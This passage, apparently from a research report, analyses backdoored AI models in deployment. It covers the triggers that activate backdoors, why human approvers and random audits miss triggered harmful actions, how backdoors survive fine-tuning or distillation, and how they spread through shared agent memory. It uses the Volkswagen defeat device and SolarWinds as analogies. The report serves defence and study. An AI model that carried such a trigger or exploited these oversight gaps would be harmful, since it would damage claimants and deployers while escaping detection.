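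Preventing I, D or T means finding something hidden or guessing its trigger, which nobody can yet do dependably. Preventing A is a more ordinary security problem. A separate program can check each proposed action against fixed rules and refuse some, such as any bulk deletion, without knowing why the model proposed them. This works only if every action passes through the program and the agent cannot change the rules. A list of permissions in the model's own instructions would not meet these conditions. To prevent U, an organisation can keep backups that the agents' credentials cannot alter, with at least one copy offline or under separate administration.

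Matsuoka notes that protected recovery does not undo the first local deletion and only stops it from growing into lasting or widespread loss. Recovery also cannot help with leaks, since restoring a file does not remove a copy that a stranger holds. His separate list of conditions for a leak therefore does not include recovery. It has five conditions: the agent needs access to a secret, an active trigger, authority to act and a permitted way out, and somebody must be able to receive the data.

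He then applies the model to four deployments:

| Deployment | Assumed controls | What a backdoor could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only model on a local machine | No tools, credentials, independent network access or lasting memory | Manipulate text or persuade a user to disclose something |
| Isolated agent with tools | Sandbox, fixed start-up settings, no outside or agent-to-agent messages, recoverable snapshot | Destroy its disposable workspace until someone restores it |
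| Networked fleet with shared memory | Few: broad tools, common credentials, changeable add-ons, no independent recovery | Destroy data across the fleet and reinfect repaired agents |
| Hardened networked fleet | Signed releases, controlled memory writes, filtered messages, narrow permissions, unalterable backups and outside logs | Cause isolated failures without mass damage |

The two fleets could run the same backdoored model, so the difference in damage comes entirely from the assumed controls. Matsuoka based the comparison on analysis, without running attack experiments or assigning probabilities to the conditions. He proposes testing the result by making one outside control absolute and checking whether an adaptive model can get around it. The ranking also reflects the kind of harm he chose. A chat-only model cannot delete a fleet's data, but a judge or nurse who acts on its text supplies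 the authority that the software lacks.

### Controls and what they cost in speed

Narrow permissions limit what a backdoored system can do when a trigger appears. Railway already offered tokens that covered a single project, but Abdelwahab admits that the easiest way through its setup created a token with far more access than the work required. Tight limits can also prevent useful work. Matsuoka cites a design called CaMeL, which completed 67% of the tasks in a standard agent test while enforcing its security rules. He also cites a survey of 82 public configurations of one agent framework, which found that none enabled a sandbox that had stopped an attack in testing.

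Delaying an action that can't be undone gives people time to cancel it. Railway now holds all deletions for 48 hours, including deletions of backups. This does little harm when someone is clearing out old data, but a similar delay could cause harm if it applied to an urgent payment or a medical order.

Delaying an agent's changes to files need not slow it down. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds the changes aside until the user accepts them, and the agent cannot accept its own changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it matched the usual success rate of 99% and needed fewer interactions with the user. Agents also noticed and reversed hidden side effects in 8 of 11 other tasks, but a deployer should not count on a backdoored agent to correct itself.

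Holding back file changes does not help once an agent has read a secret or sent an email. *Parallax* (2026) therefore combines snapshots, which protect local data, with human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems. Protected backups also require somebody to pay for the extra copies, keep their credentials separate and practise restoring them.

Requiring approval slows every task that needs it. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules, which require permission before any action that is not freely restorable, to recorded agent runs. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the agent would have had to stop 1,904 times. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a pause.

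### Whether a human approver makes an action reversible

Requiring human approval can reduce how often a system's harmful requests are carried out, but it doesn't make the approved actions any easier to undo. The benefit depends on how often the approver recognises a harmful request, and for that the approver needs information that doesn't come from the system under suspicion.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what approvers need to see. In the study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent then asked to send the auditor an ordinary-looking file that it had built from the raw invoices.

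| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

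Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts may have helped further, by an adjusted estimate of 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval included zero. The history came from a recorder that tracked the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account. Even so, approvers with the best display allowed almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. If each request had the same independent chance of approval, an attacker who made five attempts would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

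Real approvers may do worse, because a rare trigger would give them far fewer harmful requests to practise on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers come to over-trust automated output and stop keeping their own understanding of the task. Repeated requests then make approval a reflex, which AI companies identify as a core vulnerability in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising it, but an interruption comes too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

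Hossain and colleagues also let their monitor block actions without asking anyone. For one agent, this cut the share of runs in which an unsafe action went through from 43.3% to 5.0%. That supports Matsuoka's preference for authorisation outside the model, though the monitor didn't block every unsafe action.

A bookkeeper who only reads the assistant's note that the bank details match will approve the fraudulent payment along with all the others. Calling suppliers before paying gives the bookkeeper independent information, as long as the phone number comes from the firm's own records.

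## How long the misbehaviour runs before it is found and stopped

Most deployments have no independent check on each case, so a backdoor goes on doing harm until someone notices, works out what is wrong and takes the system out of service. A bookkeeper who calls every supplier, by contrast, would catch the first fraudulent payment. Suppose an insurer uses a model to value claims, and a hidden rule makes it undervalue those with a certain combination of facts. To stop this, the insurer has to get through five stages, any of which can take months.

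| Stage | In the insurer's case | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| The harm becomes visible | A repair costs more than the insurer paid | The true outcome arrives late or never |
| Someone connects it to the system | A claimant or employee blames the valuation | Claimants cannot compare their payments with other people's |
| Someone recognises that the fault is conditional | An investigator finds what the undervalued claims have in common | Ordinary error is a plausible explanation, and there are few examples |
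| The insurer withdraws the system | Staff switch to another model or to manual work | No replacement is ready, or the provider disputes the fault |
| The insurer traces past cases | Staff find and correct every undervalued claim | The logs lack the inputs or the model version |

The first three stages make up the detection lag. New claimants continue to lose money during the fourth stage, and earlier victims wait until the end of the fifth for a remedy.

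The third stage can be hard even with good evidence of harm. An investigator who has an undervalued claim knows what the model did wrong, but not which facts in the file caused it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the trigger for a known harmful action, considering only triggers with a meaning, such as a date. They succeeded on simple demonstration models but failed on more realistic ones. In the benchmark *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. The insurer could therefore have good reason to distrust its model and still not know which claims to reopen.

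### How many harmful outputs pass before the first catch

Many organisations audit a random sample of finished cases. Each case is selected with probability *f* (the audit rate), and a checker who reviews a harmful output recognises it as harmful with probability *c* (the catch rate). The audit therefore catches each triggered output (a harmful output the backdoor produces) with probability *fc*.

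Let *E* be the expected number of triggered outputs up to and including the first catch. One output always occurs. With probability 1 − *fc* the audit misses it, and the expected number still to come is again *E*. So, if the cases are independent:

*E* = 1 + (1 − *fc*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/(*fc*)

If the insurer audits 0.1% of cases and checkers recognise half of the harmful outputs they see, *E* is 1/(0.001 × 0.5), or 2,000. *E* does not depend on how many cases the system handles. In a busier system, the first catch comes sooner, but the same number of people suffer harm before then.

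To turn the count into time, divide it by the number of triggered outputs per day. With *V* cases a day, a trigger rate *q* and a firing rate *s*, the expected time is:

1/(*Vqsfc*) days

If a system handles 1,000,000 cases a day, the trigger appears in one case in 100,000, and the backdoor fires 90% of the time it appears, the system produces nine triggered outputs a day. At that rate, it takes about 222 days to produce 2,000, the average number before the first catch. The time varies widely, with an even chance that the first catch comes within about 154 days and a 5% chance that it takes more than 665.

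With the same backdoor and audit policy but only 1,000 cases a day, random audits would take more than 600 years on average to catch the backdoor, so in practice an organisation of that size would never find it through its own audits.

Like human approvers, checkers need information that does not come from the model. If each undervalued claim looks reasonable by itself, *c* may be close to zero, and the expected number of victims is then very large no matter how many cases the insurer audits.

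### Why random audits miss rare faults, and what finds them

Random audits work well for common faults. If the same system also makes ordinary mistakes in 2% of its million daily cases, a daily audit of 1,000 cases will include about 20 of them. Checkers who recognise half of these will catch the first after about two and a half hours on average, and will have about 70 examples to compare within a week.

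By the time the same audit first catches one of the backdoor's harmful outputs, the checkers will have recognised about 2,200 ordinary mistakes, and they have little reason to treat the new one differently. If it takes three examples to reveal a pattern, the backdoor will have produced about 6,000 harmful outputs over nearly two years. Auditing ten times as many cases cuts all these delays to a tenth, but the insurer still has to make about 222,000 checks for each harmful output it catches.

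The insurer can do much better by choosing which cases to check. Suppose it can pick out a group of 10,000 cases a day that includes all the triggered outputs. The table compares ways to use the same 1,000 daily checks, with a catch rate of 50% throughout.

| How the insurer spends 1,000 checks a day | Triggered outputs to the first catch | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| All on random cases | 2,000 | 222 days |
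| All on a group that includes the triggered outputs | 20 | 2.2 days |
| Half on that group, half on random cases | about 40 | about 4.4 days |
| Half on a group that misses them, half on random cases | about 4,000 | about 444 days |
| All on a group that misses them | no limit | never |

Targeted checks can fail completely if the insurer chooses the wrong group, so it makes sense to keep some random ones. The insurer can target the decisions that would do the most damage if they were wrong, such as the largest reductions in a claimant's payment, without having to guess the trigger.

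The insurer could also choose which claims to check by running every claim through a second model and sending a person the ones on which the two models disagree. If the models disagree on about 1% of ordinary claims, and the second model does not also undervalue the triggered claims, this produces the group of 10,000 in the table. This requires running a second model on every claim, in addition to the human checks.

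The second model has to be trained independently of the first, as well as carry a different brand. Developers often train one model on another's answers, which is called distillation. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) reviews evidence that a model trained this way can inherit an unwanted trait from its teacher, even after filtering removes the training documents that obviously show it. Two models with the same teacher or base model might therefore make the same hidden mistake and never disagree about it.

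Tracking outcomes can reveal harm that nobody could see in the output itself. If the insurer later learns what every repair cost, it can compare each valuation with the actual bill. This covers all cases, but only after a delay. If bills arrive after 90 days, the backdoor will produce about 810 harmful outputs before the first bill can expose it, which is fewer than half of the 2,000 expected under random audits. Outcome tracking is not available for decisions with no later bill or other result to compare.

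### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel vehicles are the best-documented example of a product that passed official tests by behaving differently during them. Volkswagen installed software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during a test. Such software is known as a defeat device under US law. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a figure of about 590,000 affected vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. Volkswagen's *The Emissions Issue* gives a worldwide figure of around eleven million.

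Regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. Each test followed a published pattern of speeds, which the software recognised. The software also used the position of the steering wheel, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. When these inputs did not match a test, the software weakened the emissions controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

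Volkswagen's emissions software acted like a backdoor whose trigger was the absence of a test. That condition held in almost all normal driving and in none of the standard tests, so running more of those tests could not have exposed the software. Volkswagen needed a new certificate for each model year and kept obtaining them. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues conclude that regulators had almost no chance of discovering such software during a test that measured only exhaust emissions.

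Volkswagen admitted in a statement of facts agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice that parts began to fail in some of its cars around 2012, and that its engineers suspected the cars were staying in test mode too long on the road. The engineers explained this to two supervisors, who told them to destroy the document illustrating the software. Volkswagen then improved the cars' ability to recognise a test. It installed the change during maintenance on cars already in use, and told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve the vehicles.

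The outside discovery came from researchers who were not looking for cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could meet strict limits (Thiruvengadam, 2019). It hired a team at West Virginia University for about $69,000, after the team had first proposed a budget of about $194,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* reports that the team drove three cars over set routes in California with portable measuring equipment on board. The team also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and tested two of the three in a laboratory.

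*WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) reports that one Volkswagen exceeded the US emissions standard on the road by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. A smaller gap might not have raised suspicion. Dan Carder, a member of the team, said of later tests that road results three to four times the laboratory values would not be surprising (West Virginia University, 2017).

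The team measured the cars in spring 2013 and dated its report 15 May 2014 (Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna, 2014). Volkswagen did not admit the cause to California's regulator until 3 September 2015. For much of that time, regulators could see the harm and knew which cars produced it, but did not know that it depended on a hidden condition. They asked increasingly detailed questions and ran their own tests. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes more than 18 months in which Volkswagen employees offered innocent technical explanations. The device ran for more than six years before the admission.

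An AI backdoor that rarely activates would be harder to detect than Volkswagen's defeat device in one respect, because Volkswagen's software weakened the emissions controls whenever someone drove the cars normally. A small road study was therefore enough to reveal the problem. If the software had weakened the controls on only one trip in 100,000, the team would almost certainly have found nothing wrong with the three cars it tested. However, Volkswagen knew about the device and misled investigators, which made their work harder. An AI provider that was itself the victim of a poisoned dataset would have reason to help them.

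The EPA announced within a week of its violation notice that it would screen for defeat devices. A later settlement required Volkswagen to test its vehicles with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed them. ICCT (2020) calls for more measurements of real-world emissions, partly to find out whether other defeat devices remain undiscovered.

Repairs took years longer, with US regulators rejecting one proposed fix in September 2017 and still approving others in July 2018. Volkswagen's *Affected vehicles in the EU/rest of world* reports that around ten million vehicles outside the US and Canada had the engine type involved, and that the company was making technical measures available for virtually all of them.

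### Whether anyone can remove a backdoor after discovery

A model's owner can replace its files much faster than a carmaker can recall cars. But a clean replacement may not exist, particularly if the organisation has spent months adapting the model to its work. The organisation may then want to remove the backdoor and keep the rest of the model.

The chances of removing a backdoor are best when the trigger is known. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared a model's average internal activity with and without the trigger. The difference is a pattern of activity associated with the backdoor. They then edited the weights so that the middle and later layers no longer produced that pattern. The table shows how often the backdoors fired, averaged over six backdoors in each of two models with about four billion parameters.

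| Treatment | Gemma model | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Further training on ordinary examples | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| The same training, with the trigger added to the examples | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| Editing the weights | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Further training on good examples, an obvious first response, reduced how often the backdoors fired by less than half on average. Kim and colleagues' edit reduced it much more, with little loss of general ability. The edit completely stopped a backdoor that inserted a secret key into code, but it worked least well on one that made the model refuse requests, which still fired up to 15.5% of the time. Even a 5% firing rate may be enough for an attacker who can try many times.

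Removing a backdoor can also make a model less safe. The backdoor's direction overlapped with those the model uses to refuse dangerous requests. In one test, removing it without protecting refusal raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, while protecting four refusal directions limited the increase to about six points. An organisation that repairs a model therefore needs to repeat its safety tests as well as check that the trigger no longer works.

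Another approach, called steering, tries to switch the backdoor off while the model is running, without changing its weights. It adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models with up to eight billion parameters. They first derived the vector from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on detecting sleeper agents, but it worked no better than vectors in random directions. No single vector switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models.

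Steering derived from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't have the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. A deployer who used such a test to approve a steered model might return a badly impaired system to service.

Evidence on removing unknown backdoors is mixed. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses known backdoors to help eliminate unknown ones. It reports average firing rates of 3% to 6% after treatment in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Its triggers were a word, a sentence and a paragraph. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), training a model to drop one backdoor sometimes removed others too, but two backdoors stayed almost fully active unless the training targeted their own type. A deployer who doesn't know the trigger cannot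 directly tell whether the training has removed the backdoor.

A low firing rate after treatment may also mean that the behaviour is still present but harder to trigger. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This evidence is indirect, because forgetting facts is a different task from removing a backdoor, but it is a reason to doubt a repair tested only with the original trigger.

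Replacing a system that makes important decisions is therefore safer than repairing it. The replacement, like a second model used for comparison, needs a separate training history to reduce the risk that it shares the backdoor. An earlier version of the same model is safe only if the backdoor was added after that version, and a new model distilled from the old one could inherit the backdoor.

### Why version records matter

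A deployer can choose a safe earlier version only if it knows which versions it ran, when it ran them and what changed between them. Old versions also help investigators. For a model fine-tuned from one with public weights, *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes examining the weights, without the training data, to find behaviour acquired during fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap found that comparing a fine-tuned model with its base version helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. Neither method is possible for a customer whose provider updates a hosted model and keeps no accessible copy of the previous one.

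Contag and colleagues traced the spread of Volkswagen's defeat device through old versions of the engine software. Once they knew what the device looked like in the code, they wrote a program to search for it in 926 copies, and found a potential defeat device in 406, covering eight years. A rule learned in a model's weights is harder to read than code, so a similar search would probably have to run the trigger on each stored version of the model and observe the result.

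The deployer also needs records of individual cases. Over 222 days, the system with a million cases a day would handle 222 million, about 2,000 of them with harmful outputs. If the deployer kept the inputs and investigators know the trigger, a search would narrow the 222 million to about 2,220 cases for people to review. If it kept only the decisions and the version behind each one, it could rule out cases from before the backdoored version but would have to reconsider all the rest. If it kept none of these records, it might have to write to everyone and ask victims to come forward, although most would have no way of knowing they were victims.

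## How many people one compromised model reaches

An insurer that finds a backdoor in its claims model and withdraws the model protects only its own customers. If 49 other insurers use the same model, their customers keep losing money until those insurers find out too. Fan-out is the number of people, organisations or devices affected through one shared model, update or component, and it comes in four kinds.

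| Kind of fan-out | Example | What spreads the backdoor | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many cases at one deployer | One insurer values every claim with one model | The insurer's own copy | The insurer |
| Many deployers of one product | Fifty insurers buy the same valuation tool | The vendor's release | The vendor, or each insurer for itself |
| Many products on one base model | A valuation tool and a legal assistant both adapt the same public model | The base model's weights | Each product's maker, since nobody can recall a downloaded model |
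| Agent to agent | An assistant saves a poisoned instruction where other assistants read it | Messages, shared files and memory | Whoever controls the channels between the agents |

A few companies dominate the market for AI models, so one model commonly serves many users. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the language models that businesses pay to use through an API. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that applications in healthcare, finance and education now rely on a few models, so one fault can appear in all of these sectors at once. It adds that regulators struggle to track everything that relies on a given model.

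### Whether a second opinion is independent

A claimant who distrusts a valuation may ask another company for a second one. If both companies' tools contain the same hidden rule, the same facts in the file can trigger it in both, and the matching answers will wrongly reassure the claimant.

A base model's backdoor may survive in some products adapted from it and not in others. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), researchers trained backdoored agents further on thousands of clean examples, as a product maker might. The backdoors still worked in over 90% of triggered tests on one benchmark and in all of them on another. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports more varied results from 115 experiments on a model with eight billion parameters. The researchers trained a second, known backdoor into the model to test whether it would erase the original,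 and it did about 56% of the time. Otherwise, the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger began to set off the newer behaviour.

A product maker would have no reason to add a second backdoor, so 56% is not an estimate of how often ordinary adaptation removes a backdoor. But because outcomes vary, investigators who find a backdoor in one product should check every other product built on the same base model, and a clean result for one product does not show that the others are clean.

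According to research reviewed in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), a distilled model can inherit hidden traits, including backdoors, from its teacher. When the two models started from the same base, traits passed on even through unrelated data such as lists of numbers. A buyer who wants an independent second opinion therefore needs to ask which base model each product uses and which other models helped to train it. Even products with none of these models in common could share a backdoor, because the same poisoned web pages could end up in several developers' training data.

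### How often different models make the same mistakes

Separately built systems also tend to fail together without any backdoor. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a test by the software researchers Knight and Leveson, in which programs written independently to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. This happened because people with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

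Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models from different companies also shared many errors.

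Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios. They also found that more capable models behaved more alike, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. With only 21 pairs of models, they could easily have missed a modest effect that Kim and colleagues had enough data to detect. Ross and colleagues also calculated how much a user gains by averaging several models. If σ² is the variance of one model's error and ρ is the average correlation between models, the variance of the average of *N* models is:

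(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. In the data, one model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not reduce the variance below 0.010.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can make decisions worse overall even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the ones it replaces. This can happen because separate algorithms bring more independent information to the decisions as a whole.

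The people affected may see a different problem, in which the same individuals get a bad result from every system. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call this outcome homogenisation in *Picking on the Same Person*. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A value above 1 means that failures are concentrated on the same people. Models trained on the same data generally scored higher than models trained on separate samples, although their error rates were nearly identical. Sharing a base model had mixed effects. In the image experiments, models trained from scratch on one dataset failed the same people more often than models adapted from a shared base.

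Commercial systems can fail on the same inputs far more often than independent systems would. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined three commercial systems for each of three tasks. On one set of spoken commands, the systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. Some recordings may be harder for any system, so shared components may not explain the whole gap. Improving one system seldom helped the people whom all three had failed. Their cases made up 27% of the mistakes the system could have corrected, but only about 10% of those it did correct.

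These studies measured ordinary errors, and two models can share many of those without sharing a backdoor. A second model with a separate training history is therefore a useful check. But overlapping errors make a backdoor harder to recognise. If three companies undervalue the same claim, their models may share a hidden rule, but models without a backdoor also produce this pattern.

### Fifty deployers of one product

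Suppose 50 insurers use the same backdoored tool and each values 20,000 claims a day. The trigger appears in one claim in 100,000 and fires 90% of the time, so each insurer produces a harmful valuation about once every five or six days, or about 66 a year. Each audits 0.1% of its claims, and its checkers recognise half of the harmful valuations they see. The chance that one insurer catches at least one within a year is:

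1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.5)^66 ≈ 3%

The 50 insurers together produce about 3,285 harmful valuations in that year, and the chance that at least one of them catches one is:

1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.5)^3,285 ≈ 81%

| | One insurer alone | All 50 with pooled findings |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful valuations per day | 0.18 | 9 |
| Chance of at least one catch in a year | 3% | 81% |
| Chance of three or more catches in a year | under 0.001% | 23% |
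| Average time to the first catch | about 30 years | 222 days |
| Average number of harmful valuations up to the first catch | 2,000 | 2,000 in total, or 40 per insurer |

As before, the average of 2,000 harmful valuations before the first catch does not depend on the number of claims. The industry's total depends on whether insurers share their findings. If they do, and the first catch is enough to identify the fault, all of them can stop after about 2,000 harmful valuations in total. If they share nothing, each has to discover the fault itself, and the expected total is 100,000.

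A compromised model's wide reach does the most damage when deployers don't share their findings. If they pool their reports, a backdoor in a widely used tool can be discovered sooner than one in a tool used by a single insurer, although it harms people faster until then.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the dangers of monoculture are overstated. With 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether employers use one algorithm or many. They add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because the outcomes follow directly from one ranking. The argument about jobs doesn't apply to insurance claims or diagnoses, where a shared fault can harm any number of people. A single algorithm may still make faults easier to detect there, but only if someone compares outcomes across companies. In the example,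 an insurer that looks only at its own claims has a 97% chance of finding nothing in the first year.

Even if insurers pooled their findings, the one or two backdoor errors caught each year would be hard to pick out from thousands of ordinary mistakes. The insurers would have to share the claim files and the size of each loss so that an analyst could look for common features among the worst cases.

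### Activation all at once or one case at a time

A date trigger would affect all 50 insurers on the same morning. At the same volumes and firing rate, the tool would produce 900,000 harmful valuations a day. If checkers worked as the claims came in, one of them would catch a harmful valuation within minutes. But if the insurers then took four hours to withdraw the tool, it would produce another 150,000. Pooled reporting would help little, because every insurer would discover the problem at about the same time. The loss would depend on whether payments wait long enough for someone to cancel them, and whether the insurers can quickly switch to another method.

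A message that reaches every system at once could trigger their backdoors together, as a date could. Ross and colleagues ran a simulated market in which every AI trader received the same misleading commentary. When AI traders made up the whole market, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the asset's true value as in the baseline. With neutral commentary, the same models brought prices closer to the true value.

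Scattered activation leaves time for a warning, but an attacker can also use it to stay hidden. The best-known case involves ordinary software: Orion, a network management product from SolarWinds that many US government agencies used. Attackers whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the system that built Orion's releases and added hidden code there, without changing the stored source code. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that they made a test run in October 2019 and that the compromised releases went out between March and June 2020.

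Up to 18,000 customers downloaded a compromised version of SolarWinds' software. SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the download, and others ran it on servers without internet access. Most of the remaining customers showed no sign of contact with the attackers' server. The US Government Accountability Office says the attackers chose a small group of high-value customers and exploited them mainly for espionage.

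The security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, about eight months after the first compromised release, and later informed SolarWinds. On 13 December, the US government's cybersecurity agency issued an emergency directive to federal agencies (GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021)). Because the attackers used their access sparingly, fewer victims had a chance to notice it. But once one victim traced the intrusion to Orion, thousands of other customers knew what to look for.

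### Spread from agent to agent

Agents that read each other's messages or files can spread a harmful instruction even if they come from different vendors. According to *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this requires a usable path between the agents and a recipient that adopts the harmful behaviour. Removing the path or resetting the affected agents can contain the spread even if the model cannot resist the instruction.

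Matsuoka borrows a calculation from epidemiology to show why assessing each group of agents separately can be misleading. His example has networked agents, which can write to shared memory, and more isolated agents, which still read some of what the networked ones produce. The table gives the average number of other agents that one compromised agent compromises before somebody removes it.

| Compromised agent | New networked agents, before controls | New isolated agents, before controls | New networked agents, after controls | New isolated agents, after controls |
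|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Before controls, a networked agent compromises only 0.75 others of its own kind on average, and an isolated agent only 0.45. Spread within either group alone would die out. But the two groups also compromise each other. The spectral radius combines all four numbers into the factor by which the total eventually grows or shrinks with each round of spread. If *a* and *d* are the numbers within each group and *b* and *c* are the numbers between them, it equals:

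[(*a* + *d*) + √((*a* − *d*)² + 4*bc*)] / 2

Before controls, this gives 1.092, so the number of compromised agents grows by about 9% a round. Isolating messages, quarantining imported files, locking stored settings and removing compromised agents faster lower this to 0.381, and the spread soon dies out. Halving only the spread from networked to isolated agents, from 0.40 to 0.20, would also have been enough, because it gives about 0.96, which is below 1.

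Matsuoka invented all eight inputs to illustrate the method, so neither result is an estimate for any real fleet. The calculation leaves out vendor updates and broadcast triggers, which can reach every agent without spreading from one agent to another.

Agents can also differ widely from the average in how far they spread an attack. In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 43% of the agents compromised in the first 30 time steps never passed the attack on, while the most active 20% accounted for 62% of the spread. An organisation could therefore prevent much of the spread by screening the files of the agents whose files are most widely read.

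### Staged releases, different models and shared reports

A vendor can limit fan-out by releasing an update to a few customers first. This works well for common faults. If five of the 50 insurers try a new version for a month, their audits will reveal within a day or so an ordinary error that affects 2% of claims, but they have only about a 1% chance of catching the backdoor from the example. A month's trial of the compromised Orion software would also have ended long before anyone detected the attack. Against a date trigger, a staged release helps only if the date arrives before the release is complete. When an update fixes a security problem, a staged release also leaves the customers who receive it last exposed for longer.

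Using different models limits how many organisations one backdoor can reach. If the 50 insurers split equally among five unrelated models, a backdoor in one model affects ten insurers, but there are five models that might contain one. If each model is as likely to have a backdoor as a single shared model would be, the expected number of affected insurers stays the same, and the split only makes it less likely that all 50 are affected. Detection also slows down because only ten insurers contribute findings on each model, which lowers the chance of catching a backdoor within a year from 81% to 28%.

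The insurers gain more if they use the different models to check each other, as in the earlier example of running a second model on every claim. SolarWinds now builds each software release in three separate environments with separate credentials and compares the results. Separately trained AI models have different weights even if all of them are clean, so a developer has to compare their answers instead. Each extra model also adds to the cost of testing, record-keeping and staff training.

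Using models with different brand names does not guarantee this protection. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measured how many distinct attacks it takes to defeat a given share of a group of models. In one experiment, after they trained 20 varied image classifiers on labels from a single teacher model, it took fewer attacks to defeat 85% of them, although each classifier was about as easy to fool as before. Groups of language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus also shared more weaknesses than the models they were built from. The study concerned manipulated inputs, not planted backdoors, but it shows that testing each model alone can miss a weakness they all share.

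Of these measures, only shared incident reporting uses wide deployment to speed up detection. It requires companies to disclose faults to competitors or a central body, which may expose customer data and invite lawsuits. An early public report could also reveal the trigger to people who would use it against deployers still running the model, so a central body may need to warn those deployers privately first.

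GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) found that a central forum for government agencies and private companies improved coordination in the response to the SolarWinds attack, but that sharing information between agencies was often slow and difficult. Agencies had also preserved different amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect.

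## Combining the properties into one assessment

An insurer worried about a backdoor in its claims model could audit more claims, allow more time to correct payments, or let staff overrule the model more often. To compare these measures, the insurer needs an estimate that combines all the properties.

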